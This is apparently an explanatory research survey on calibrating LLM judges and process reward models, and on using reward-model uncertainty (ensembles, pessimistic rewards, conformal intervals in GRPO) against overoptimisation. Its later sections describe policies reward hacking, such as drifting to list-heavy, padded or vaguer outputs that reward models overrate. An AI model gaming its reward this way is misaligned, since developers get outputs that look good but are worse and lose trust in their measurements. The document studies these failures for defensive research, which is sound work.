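The probe had the lowest average error on three of the four datasets, including JudgeBench, which it had not seen in training. It needs one call and a small calculation, so it takes about a tenth of the compute of ten samples. The researchers also report the Kuiper statistic, which avoids the choice of bins, and found broadly the same pattern. To compute it, they sort the judgments by confidence, keep a running total of the gaps between outcome and confidence, and take the difference between the highest and lowest totals.

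The probe's confidence was too low on RewardBench because it had learned its typical confidence on harder questions. This is a familiar failure when a judge's calibration is applied to a new task. Radharapu and colleagues argue that caution is desirable where mistakes have serious consequences, but an underconfident probe also sends many correct verdicts to a human reviewer.

The probe mostly corrected the level of confidence and did little to show which verdicts were wrong. Its AUROC on JudgeBench was between 0.52 and 0.71, depending on the judge. It was the best method for five of the seven judges in that comparison, but never by more than two percentage points. Its score of 0.52 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge was barely better than chance, so it would hardly help a developer decide which of that judge's verdicts to check.

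The results for stated confidence also differ from those of Tian and colleagues. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judge had an ECE of 0.145 on JudgeBench here, while Llama-3.3-70B had 0.474 in theirs. The prompts, the number of pairs and possibly the scoring rules differ, so a judge's calibration error is a property of the whole procedure, not just the model.

Probes need labelled verdicts and access to the judge's hidden states, which companies don't usually offer for proprietary models. A probe may also need retraining whenever the judge changes.

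### Results on newer judges in 2026

Token probabilities have become less useful for some newer judges. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found in *VERDI* that these probabilities rise above 0.999 when the judge writes its verdict in a structured format such as JSON, so they barely differ between reliable and doubtful verdicts. For three Qwen3.5 judges, the probabilities tended to be higher when the verdict was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.49.

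VERDI instead estimates confidence from the reasoning the judge has already written. It checks whether the steps support the verdict, how clearly the claims favour one side, and whether the reasoning refers to actual evidence. A logistic regression combines these signals. The AUROC, which measures discrimination rather than calibration, was 0.72 to 0.91 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.66 to 0.80 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.56 to 0.70 for the Qwen3.5 judges.

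Stated confidence has become better calibrated, at least with the right prompt. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested up to 18 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompt includes a warning that the judge has been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue for both possible verdicts before choosing. On 2,700 examples where the judge decides whether a text is faithful to its source, the prompt lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error, measured with bins holding equal numbers of examples, from 8.9% to 3.8%. Newer models lost little accuracy with this prompt, but models from before 2025 became noticeably less accurate.

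Hsiao also compared stated confidence with G-Eval, a method that averages the possible ratings weighted by their token probabilities, on four GPT models. For each method, Hsiao measured how much agreement with human ratings declined on more subjective tasks. In the GPT-5 models, agreement declined less with stated confidence. A smaller decline doesn't establish better calibration, and it can result from lower agreement on the objective tasks. The experiments didn't include mathematics or code, so they don't show whether the new prompt would reduce the overconfidence seen on JudgeBench.

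Many proprietary judges don't provide token probabilities. Claude models never have, and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so developers using these judges have to estimate confidence from the text of one call or several.

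## Calibrating scores for partial solutions

Verifiers and judges usually grade finished answers, which are already right or wrong. A process reward model also scores unfinished solutions, which could still lead to a right or wrong answer.

Many process reward models learn from rollouts generated by a particular policy, so a score can be read as the probability that this policy will finish the solution correctly. However, the process reward model's input doesn't specify which policy will continue the solution.

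### Whose success the score predicts

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a score $r$ into two parts:

$$r - q_{\text{use}} = (r - q_{\text{label}}) + (q_{\text{label}} - q_{\text{use}}),$$

where $q_{\text{label}}$ is the success probability under the policy that produced the training labels, and $q_{\text{use}}$ is the success probability under the policy that will actually continue. Suppose the score is 0.85, the labelling policy succeeds 80% of the time, and a smaller policy succeeds 30% of the time. The score is 0.55 too high for the smaller policy. Only 0.05 of that is a mistake about the labelling policy, so more labels from the same source could remove at most 0.05.

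Both parts appeared in experiments on problems with images. When the evaluation labels came from the same source as the training labels, errors centred on zero for a familiar dataset but were much larger for a geometry dataset left out of training. When a 2-billion-parameter policy continued the partial solutions, the scores were too high on average, even on familiar problems.

### Counting successes from each partial solution

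Park and colleagues correct a process reward model for one policy. They take 500 questions from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and have the policy write eight solutions to each. They cut every solution after each step and have the policy continue from each cut eight times. The label for each partial solution is the fraction of its continuations that reach the correct answer, so three out of eight gives 0.375.

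This takes a lot of compute. With 20 steps per solution, it requires $500 \times 8 \times 20 \times 8 = 640{,}000$ continuations, and a new policy requires a new set. The labels are also noisy. If the true success probability is 0.1, there is a 43% chance that all eight continuations fail and the label is 0.

The original output layer produces a probability that the latest step is "good" rather than "bad". Park and colleagues replace it with three outputs, for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success probability. All three start at the original probability, and training then adjusts them together with small adapters inside the network. The loss for one partial solution is the quantile loss already described for whole responses, averaged over the three outputs:

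$$L = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{\beta}\Big[\beta\,\max(0,\ \tilde p - \hat r_\beta) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\ \hat r_\beta - \tilde p)\Big],$$

where $\tilde p$ is the observed success rate, $\hat r_\beta$ is the output for quantile $\beta$, and $\beta$ is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. At $\beta = 0.1$, an overestimate costs nine times as much as an equal underestimate, so training lowers this output until only about 10% of success rates fall below it.

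### How far off the scores were

The main tests used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong open process reward model, and six policies. MATH500 contains 500 problems similar to those used for calibration, and the AIME set contains 60 harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 competitions. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), which compares the median output after calibration with observed success rates.

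| Policy | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Most of the original error came from scores that were too high, which accounted for 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH500 and at least 96% on AIME.

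Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worse for weaker policies. That fits the results on MATH500, where the error for the smallest Llama model was almost three times that for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On AIME, however, the smallest Llama model had the lowest error, although it solves only 0.4% of the problems. The two R1 models, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, had the highest errors. One possible reason is that a weak policy's mistakes on hard problems are easy to spot, while a stronger policy's wrong solutions look convincing.

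The low errors on AIME after calibration are less impressive than they seem. The smallest Llama model almost always fails on these problems, so scoring every partial solution zero would also give an ECE of about 0.004. Average calibration error, which gives every bin equal weight, was still 0.13 for this model and 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the few high scores that remained were still unreliable.

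Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it cannot correct a score of 0.9 for a partial solution whose true success probability is 0.1. Park and colleagues also tried isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function to the scores, and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the average success rate in its bin. Both can turn 0.9 into 0.1, but only by changing every score of 0.9, including those on easy problems. All three methods helped with some weak policies on MATH500 but generally did poorly on AIME. The fine-tuned model can also use the question's content and how far the solution has progressed.

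### From a probability to a number of samples

A calibrated success probability can tell a system how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then $n$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a chance of at least $C$ that one or more succeed, the system needs

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)} \right\rceil$$

attempts. Park and colleagues call this approach instance-adaptive scaling. For a 95% chance, it takes 5 samples at $p = 0.5$ and 29 at $p = 0.1$. If the score is 0.5 but the true probability is 0.1, the system draws 5 samples and has only a 41% chance of getting a correct answer. The opposite error wastes 24 samples but doesn't reduce the chance of success.

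This asymmetry is the reason to use a low quantile. Suppose that among questions that look alike to the scorer, half have a success probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1. The mean is 0.5, which calls for 5 samples. With 5 samples, the easy questions almost always get a correct answer, but the hard ones get one only 41% of the time, so the average is 70%. The 10th percentile is 0.1, which calls for 29 samples and raises the average to 98%.

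Park and colleagues prove that a lower bound of this kind guarantees a success rate of at least $C(1-\tilde\beta)$, where $\tilde\beta$ is the quantile level $\beta$ or somewhat higher. With their settings, $C = 0.99$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the guaranteed rate is at most 89%. The guarantee requires unlimited samples, new questions from the same source as the calibration questions, and a selector that always recognises a correct answer. None of these conditions holds for the AIME tests.

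### Compute saved and accuracy kept

In the best-of-N experiments, the system used the calibrated model to set the number of samples, up to 64, from the question alone. It then used the original model to rank the solutions. The table gives accuracy for three of the policies.

| Policy and benchmark | One sample | Best of 64 | Adaptive, original scores | Adaptive, calibrated scores | Share of the 64 samples used, calibrated |
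|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME | 8.9% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 18.9% | 91% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% | 18.0% | 96% |

With the original scores, the system drew an average of 1.04 samples per MATH500 question. At $C = 0.99$, a single sample is enough only if the score is at least 0.99, so nearly every question must have started with a score that high. The average was the same for all six policies because the original model receives the same question whichever policy answers it.

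Across the six policies, calibrated scores reduced the number of samples on MATH500 by 36% to 77% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points. On AIME they reduced the number of samples by at most 9%, because these policies solve few AIME problems and any question with a lower bound below about 0.07 gets all 64 samples. The differences in accuracy on AIME are mostly noise, since a single problem out of 60 changes accuracy by 1.7 points.

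These savings are relative to drawing 64 samples for every question. A fixed budget of 15 or 20 samples might also keep most of the accuracy on MATH500, so the table doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from adapting to each question. The system did adapt sensibly, drawing about four times as many samples for the hardest MATH500 problems as for the easiest.

Park and colleagues also applied the method to beam search, either keeping fewer partial solutions or extending each one fewer times. For R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, extending each partial solution fewer times used 37% of the usual compute and raised accuracy from 82.8% to 87.4%. Each result comes from a single run. Ordinary beam search was also a weak baseline for this policy, reaching 13.3% on AIME, below the 14.1% from a single sample.

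Better calibration doesn't make up for poor ranking. ReasonEval-7B, another process reward model, started out better calibrated than the Qwen model, but using it to pick the best of 64 R1-Qwen-7B solutions lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 75.6% to 62.8%. Adaptive sampling with ReasonEval reached 70.2%, mainly because ReasonEval, which ranks poorly, had fewer solutions to choose from.

### A full distribution of success probabilities

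Park and colleagues' model outputs only the three quantiles chosen before training, and it doesn't guarantee that they are in the right order. It could output a 10th percentile of 0.4 and a median of 0.3, even though a 10th percentile can't exceed the median. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems with conditional optimal transport.

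Optimal transport rearranges one distribution into another with the least total movement. On a line, when movement is measured by squared distance, the best rearrangement keeps points in order. Ma and colleagues learn such a map from the original scores to observed success rates. The map depends on the process reward model's hidden state, so it can differ between partial solutions. It is the slope of a function that the network design keeps convex, so it never decreases as its input rises. Quantiles therefore cannot cross, and a developer can compute any quantile without retraining.

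The system can then use the whole distribution to set the number of samples. With $M$ evenly spaced quantiles $p_1, \dots, p_M$, it chooses the smallest $N$ for which

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[1-(1-p_m)^N\big] \ge C.$$

If half the questions have a success probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, it takes 22 samples to have a 95% chance of at least one success on a randomly chosen question. Using the mean probability gives 5 samples, and using the 10th percentile gives 29.

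With the Qwen process reward model, optimal transport improved calibration more than quantile regression did. The table gives the average reduction in error across the same six policies.

| Benchmark and measure | Optimal transport | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Brier score | 44% | 25% |
| MATH500, ECE | 70% | 47% |
| AIME, Brier score | 66% | 47% |
| AIME, ECE | 52% | 25% |

The quantile-regression baseline is a single linear layer on fixed hidden states, whereas Park and colleagues also adapt the network, so the comparison doesn't test their full method. Ma and colleagues score optimal transport by its mean prediction and quantile regression by its median. This favours optimal transport on the Brier score, because the mean minimises expected squared error. The MATH500 figures include questions used in training. On AIME, the ECE after optimal transport was still at least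 0.30 for five of the six policies.

The result also depends on the process reward model. With Math-Shepherd, optimal transport worsened the Brier score on AIME by 52% on average, and quantile regression worsened it by 62%. For R1-Qwen-7B, the ECE rose from 0.22 to 0.55 after optimal transport. Ma and colleagues warn that their method cannot recover useful uncertainty estimates when the original scores are unreliable, and that it is sensitive to differences between training and test problems. A team therefore needs some labelled problems of the new kind to check whether calibration has helped.

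### Weighting several reward estimates

BayesianPRM, Qiao and colleagues' own method, addresses both parts of the error in their formula. It trains 20 heads on one shared language model. Each head estimates the success probability, and a separate network sets each head's weight for a given partial solution.

The weighting network learns from held-out rollouts. If $K$ of $N$ continuations succeed, a head that predicted $r_m$ has the likelihood

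$$\binom{N}{K} r_m^K (1-r_m)^{N-K}.$$

Suppose 8 of 16 continuations succeed, and one head predicted a success rate of 0.4 while another predicted 0.8. The observed count is about 26 times as likely under the first prediction, so Bayes' rule would give the first head 96% of the weight. The method's chosen setting raises the likelihood to the 20th power, which favours the better head far more strongly. A new partial solution has no counts, so the network has to predict the weights from the text and the heads' estimates.

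A further step makes the combined score more cautious by multiplying each weight by $e^{-r_m/0.05}$. If two heads with equal weights predict 0.6 and 0.5, their weights become 0.12 and 0.88, and the combined score falls from 0.55 to 0.51. If both predict 0.9, the score stays at 0.9. This step can therefore reduce an overestimate only when the heads disagree, and it applies the same caution whichever policy continues the solution. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the right amount of caution varies between datasets and policies, and that lowering scores helps mainly when they are too high.

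They tested the method on four benchmarks of questions with images, using InternVL3-8B as the policy. In this comparison, the calibration labels also came from InternVL3-8B. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks.

| Method | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.260 | 0.290 | 54.5% |
| Quantile regression | 0.167 | 0.187 | 56.0% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.123 | 0.126 | 56.8% |

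The quantile-regression model is Qiao and colleagues' own adaptation of Park and colleagues' method to images. BayesianPRM's ECE was about a third lower than that model's, but its best-of-16 accuracy was only 0.7 points higher. Standard deviations across three training runs were 0.3 to 0.9 points on individual benchmarks, so the gain in accuracy is much less certain than the gain in calibration.

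In the paper's main experiment, where the held-out labels came from older InternVL2.5 models, BayesianPRM's ECE was 0.186 instead of 0.126. Labels from the policy that will continue the solution therefore seem to help even a method designed to handle a change of policy.

Predicting a distribution doesn't guarantee calibration either. BetaPRM, another recent model, outputs a mean success probability and a second number for how concentrated the distribution is around that mean. In the main experiment, its ECE was 0.286, worse than the 0.257 of a standard process reward model.

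### Outcome and process reward models in 14 domains

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where process reward models have traditionally done well. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares process reward models with outcome reward models, which score a complete solution, in 14 domains including law and health. It tests a discriminative version of each, which outputs a score directly, and a generative version, which writes out a check of the solution before giving a verdict.

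In mathematics, discriminative process models beat discriminative outcome models, but the two were about equal across the 14 domains. Generative process models did worse across those domains, and generative outcome models were the most reliable overall. The generative outcome model was also slower, taking 0.057 seconds per solution compared with 0.0005 for the discriminative models.

Lee and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the length of solutions. Their process models reject a solution if any step looks wrong, so each step adds a chance of rejecting a correct solution. If a model accepts each correct step 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it accepts 82% of correct ten-step solutions but 36% of correct 50-step solutions. Process models also did badly on solutions in which a mistake is later corrected, which made up 15% of the cases in a mathematics benchmark.

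Training data caused further problems. A language model labelled the steps in the 14 domains, and when the researchers added errors to human step labels in mathematics, the discriminative process model deteriorated quickly. The generative process model deteriorated less, but its training set included only written checks that matched every step label up to the first error. This filter removed many long solutions, so the training examples were shorter than the test examples.

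The comparison measures how useful the models are for selecting answers, not how well calibrated they are. Its two metrics are best-of-N accuracy and F1, which here depends only on whether each score is above or below 0.5. A model that gave every correct solution 0.51 and every wrong one 0.49 would do perfectly on both, even though its scores would be far from the true probabilities of 1 and 0.

The process models in this comparison also use labels that record whether each step is correct, whereas the models that Park and colleagues calibrate predict how often the policy succeeds from that step. A model calibrated on rollouts could therefore give a high score to a solution with a mistake that the policy is likely to correct, but Lee and colleagues did not test such a model.

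## Using reward uncertainty in training and selection

When a developer trains a policy against a learned reward, the measured reward usually keeps rising, but true quality often improves at first and then falls, a problem called reward overoptimisation. The policy drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates, many of which look unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If the reward model's output also has a wide spread for these responses, the developer can lower their rewards to reduce the policy's incentive to produce them.

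This is compatible with the earlier argument that a risk-neutral system needs only the mean, because that argument assumes each score is a true posterior mean. Raw scores that an optimiser has picked for being high are usually overestimates, and a deduction that grows with the spread corrects some of the error. The deduction only roughly approximates a posterior mean, which would raise an uncertain score that is unusually low, whereas the deduction lowers it further. This does little harm, since the optimiser avoids low-scoring responses anyway.

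### Turning a distribution into one reward

The usual training objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the policy before this training, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for leaving it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. If the reward is a known number, the best policy is

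$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

An extra point of reward makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to the others at $\beta = 1$, and 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$.

Hahami and colleagues work out which number should replace $r$ when the reward model outputs a distribution $p(r)$. They imagine an adversary who can swap $p$ for a worse distribution $Q$, but who pays $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence from $p$. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

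$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

To solve this, let $C = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$, which is $p$ tilted towards low rewards. Writing out $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) = -\beta\log C + \beta\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

The last term is never negative and is zero when $Q = Q^*$, so the minimum is

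$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Suppose a response has a reward of 4 or −2 with equal chance, so the mean is 1 and the variance is 9. The table compares the exact formula with a common approximation, which subtracts the variance divided by $2\beta$ from the mean.

| $\beta$ | Adversary's probability for −2 | Exact effective reward | Mean minus variance$/2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
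| Very large | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 88% | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 99.8% | −1.31 | −3.50 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | −2 | No lower limit |

When $\beta$ is large, the adversary's penalty for changing the distribution is so large that the effective reward is just the mean. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst outcome. At $\beta = 1$, the approximation gives −3.5, which is below the worst reward the response could have.

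The approximation comes from expanding the exact formula in powers of $1/\beta$:

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \dots,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\kappa_3$ the third central moment, which measures skew. For a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero and the approximation is exact.

### Three rules for ensembles

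The same formula covers the three rules that Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested on ensembles of reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*: the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a constant $c$ times the variance. If we treat the members' scores as equally likely values of the true reward, the formula approaches the mean for large $\beta$ and the lowest score for small $\beta$. The variance rule matches the approximation when $c = 1/(2\beta)$.

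The variance rule penalizes unusually high scores as much as unusually low ones. Suppose eight of ten members score one response at 0 and two score it at 4, while eight score another response at 1.6 and two score it at −2.4. Both responses have a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 2.56, so at $\beta = 1$ the variance rule gives each −0.48. The exact formula gives 0.22 to the first and −0.86 to the second, because only the second might be much worse than its mean score suggests.

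Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because five members give a poor estimate of a distribution's finer shape. Even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71% at that size. In small samples, the exact formula overestimates the effective reward on average, but its result never falls below the lowest score.

The choice of $\beta$ is harder to defend. For simplicity, the paper uses the same $\beta$ to limit how far the policy moves and to limit the adversary. Many training runs use a small penalty weight, such as 0.01. With that weight and five members, the exact formula exceeds the lowest score by at most $0.01 \times \log 5 \approx 0.016$, so in practice it is the lowest score. The variance rule would need $c = 50$, but Coste and colleagues had success with values such as 0.1. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test its recommended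 setting on a language model.

The lowest-score and variance rules need the centring described earlier for ensembles. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the lowest and median scores are meaningless without it.

Whichever rule the developer picks, the optimiser receives one number per response. The developer needs the reward distribution to compute that number, even if the training algorithm never receives the distribution itself. At $\beta = 10$, the response above has a point estimate of 1 but gets 0.56, while a response certain to have a reward of 1 would get 1.

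Pessimism also has little effect when all the responses to a prompt are equally uncertain. If four answers to a medical question each have a standard deviation of 3, the variance rule at $\beta = 1$ subtracts 4.5 from each score. The differences between the scores don't change, so neither does the best policy. Penalising uncertainty can steer a policy away from strange answers to a question, but it doesn't make the policy more cautious in an unfamiliar domain. To do that, the developer would have to strengthen the KL penalty in that domain or leave the domain out of training.

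### When optimism makes sense

A different derivation adds a bonus for uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues treat $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response counts as optimal, after shifting the rewards so that none is above zero. Averaging this probability over the reward distribution gives

$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

The optimistic reward for the response worth 4 or −2 is 1.44 at $\beta = 10$ and 3.31 at $\beta = 1$. Suppose the reference model gives the same probability to this response and to a safe one whose reward is known to be 0.8. At $\beta = 1$, training on the mean makes the uncertain response 1.2 times as likely as the safe one. Training on the optimistic reward makes it 12 times as likely, while training on the pessimistic reward makes the safe response 8 times as likely as the uncertain one.

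The bonus arises because averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ gives high rewards extra weight. Averaging $r$ itself would give the plain mean, so uncertainty alone does not justify optimism.

A better reason to choose an uncertain response is that someone will check the result. If a person rates the response once, the developer learns whether its reward is 4 or −2. The policy can then use it if the reward is 4 and return to the safe response otherwise, for an average of $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 2.4$. Without the check, always choosing the uncertain response gives an average of 1. *RewardUQ* cites several methods that add such an exploration bonus while collecting new labels. Pessimism is better suited to training against a fixed reward model, where nobody corrects an overestimate before the policy learns to exploit it.

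### Experiments with ensembles

Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human annotators. It labelled pairs of responses, and much smaller reward models, most with 44 million parameters, learned from the labels. In one version of the experiment, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. The five reward models in each ensemble learned from the same data and differed only in the random starting values of their output layers and the order of the data. The gold model then scored the responses that the policy produced or that best-of-N selected.

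With the flipped labels, choosing by the ensemble's mean score eventually made responses worse as N rose towards 12,500, but choosing by the lowest score or the variance rule did not. Coste and colleagues report that ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped ones. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold model's scale, so the shape of the curves is better evidence.

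Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in training than in selection. With PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, neither pessimistic rule fully prevented it alone. Each did when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01, without noticeably lowering the final score. A policy trained on a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which kept it so close to the reference model that its final score was lower.

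During training on noisy labels, the variance between the ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised their mean score, but only by about 20% when the objective also penalised variance. The penalty therefore kept the policy on outputs that the members scored similarly, which is useful as long as they don't all make the same mistakes.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with reward models trained on real preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each model five times. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on familiar data. They differed more under optimisation, where two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

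The table shows how often the Reddit post summaries that the largest reward models selected beat summaries from the unoptimised policy.

| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90.0% |

The ensembles averaged their members' scores, which worked about as well as any other rule. Taking the lowest score generally did worse, although cautious rules were slightly ahead with smaller reward models. A larger reward model picked the winning responses, but it had learned from the same preference data, so it could share the ensembles' errors. When the researchers used a separate language model as the evaluator, they saw more reward hacking in the trained policies.

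Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that no rule for combining scores could fix, because every reward model in the ensemble made them. About 8% of the responses in their dialogue data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length, but in a task that rewarded factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because vague summaries contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

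*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports that pessimism "practically eliminates" overoptimisation in best-of-N, while *Helping or Herding?* concludes that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. The second conclusion is the safer guide for human preference data, because the first comes from experiments that used a gold model and randomly flipped labels. A gold model is a language model with a scoring layer, so smaller models may imitate it more easily than they imitate people. Random label flips also make the errors of ensemble members differ more than a real bias in the data would.

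### Why agreement can hide an error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this limit mathematically. Suppose member $j$'s error is $c + u_j$, where $c$ is the same for all members and the $u_j$ are independent. With $J$ members, the variance of the error in the mean score is

$$\text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J},$$

while the expected disagreement, measured as the variance between members, is

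$$\frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u).$$

The shared error $c$ appears only in the first formula. Take two ensembles of five members.

| Variance of the shared error | Variance of individual errors | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The second ensemble is more accurate, but its variance penalty would be 16 times as large. Adding members doesn't remove the shared error either. If members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a hundred members reduces the error variance about as much as averaging two independent ones would.

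The scores alone can't reveal an error that all ensemble members share. Suppose every member scores a list one point above an equally long paragraph. The scores would be the same whether the list is really one point better or every member overrates lists by one point. Afrin and Shihab prove that separating the two requires outside information, such as human labels or an exact verifier.

One imperfect outside judge isn't quite enough, because random noise in its ratings looks exactly like an error that all the members share. Two outside judges with independent errors solve this, since their noise averages out when the researcher multiplies the two sets of estimated errors. A verifier and a human could have independent errors, but two closely related language models probably wouldn't.

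Another approach measures how unfamiliar a response is, instead of how much several scorers disagree about it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this idea to best-of-N, drawing on random network distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of a second, fixed random network on familiar data. The first network's errors tend to be larger on unfamiliar inputs. The paper proves that a cautious version beats ordinary best-of-N, but in a simplified setting that it does not present as a realistic model of language. A measure of unfamiliarity would also miss a flaw such as a preference for lists if the lists looked ordinary.

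Keeping the policy near its reference model is a different kind of caution, and it may not protect later training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) tests the common assumption that a policy held closer to the reference model in offline training will behave better in later online training. It finds that the assumption fails when unfamiliar responses drive reward hacking.

### Conformal intervals in GRPO

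Ensembles of large models take a lot of compute. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a single reward model, UARM, that outputs quantiles of the rating a response would get. They turn the quantiles into intervals with conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set how wide the intervals must be.

The quantiles divide the range of ratings into bins with equal predicted probability. For each held-out response, the method finds the smallest number k for which the narrowest block of k adjacent bins contains the actual rating. With 999 held-out responses and a 90% target, it takes the 900th smallest k. The interval for each new response is the narrowest block of that many bins, so it is wide where the predicted ratings are spread out.

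The guarantee comes from a ranking argument. Suppose the new response is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 responses is equally likely. Then its count is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so the chance that its rank is 900 or less is at least 90%. The guarantee holds even if the reward model is poor, although the intervals may then be too wide to be useful.

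This guarantee holds only on average. Intervals could contain the rating for 98% of chat responses but only 58% of mathematics answers, and still reach 90% overall if chat makes up four-fifths of the data. Pan and colleagues also prove a stronger guarantee for individual responses, but it holds only in the limit of a very large held-out set. It requires independent samples from one distribution, quantile estimates that approach the true quantiles, and a distribution of ratings with a single peak. A response that half of the annotators rate 1 and the other half rate 5 violates the last condition.

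During training, UARM converts the width of each interval into a noise variance $s_i^2$. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards to estimate the real differences in quality, $v$. The usual GRPO advantage then becomes

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{v}{v+s_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sqrt v},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward. Very uncertain responses have a small first factor and so hardly affect the policy. If the differences within a group are no larger than the expected noise, $v$ is close to zero and all the advantages nearly vanish. Ordinary GRPO would give such noise full influence.

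The conversion from width to noise appears to contain an error. The paper divides the full width of the interval by 1.645, the normal quantile for 90% coverage. A 90% interval for a normal distribution is $2 \times 1.645$ standard deviations wide, so the formula gives twice the correct standard deviation and four times the correct noise variance.

The formula also keeps the ordinary group mean, which an overrated response can distort. In the paper's example, a helpful answer scores 8, a padded one that ignores the instructions scores 20, and the mean of the four responses is 9. Standard GRPO gives the helpful answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one 1.66. If the noise in the score has a standard deviation of 10 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the others, UARM lowers the padded answer's advantage to about 0.40 and the helpful answer's to −0.22. Training still makes the helpful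 answer less likely because its score is below the mean.

### What UARM's experiments measured

Pan and colleagues used three datasets of rated responses to test how well the intervals identify reliable predictions. They kept the half of the test responses with the least uncertainty and compared the predicted ratings with the actual ones. As a baseline, they did the same with a random half. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

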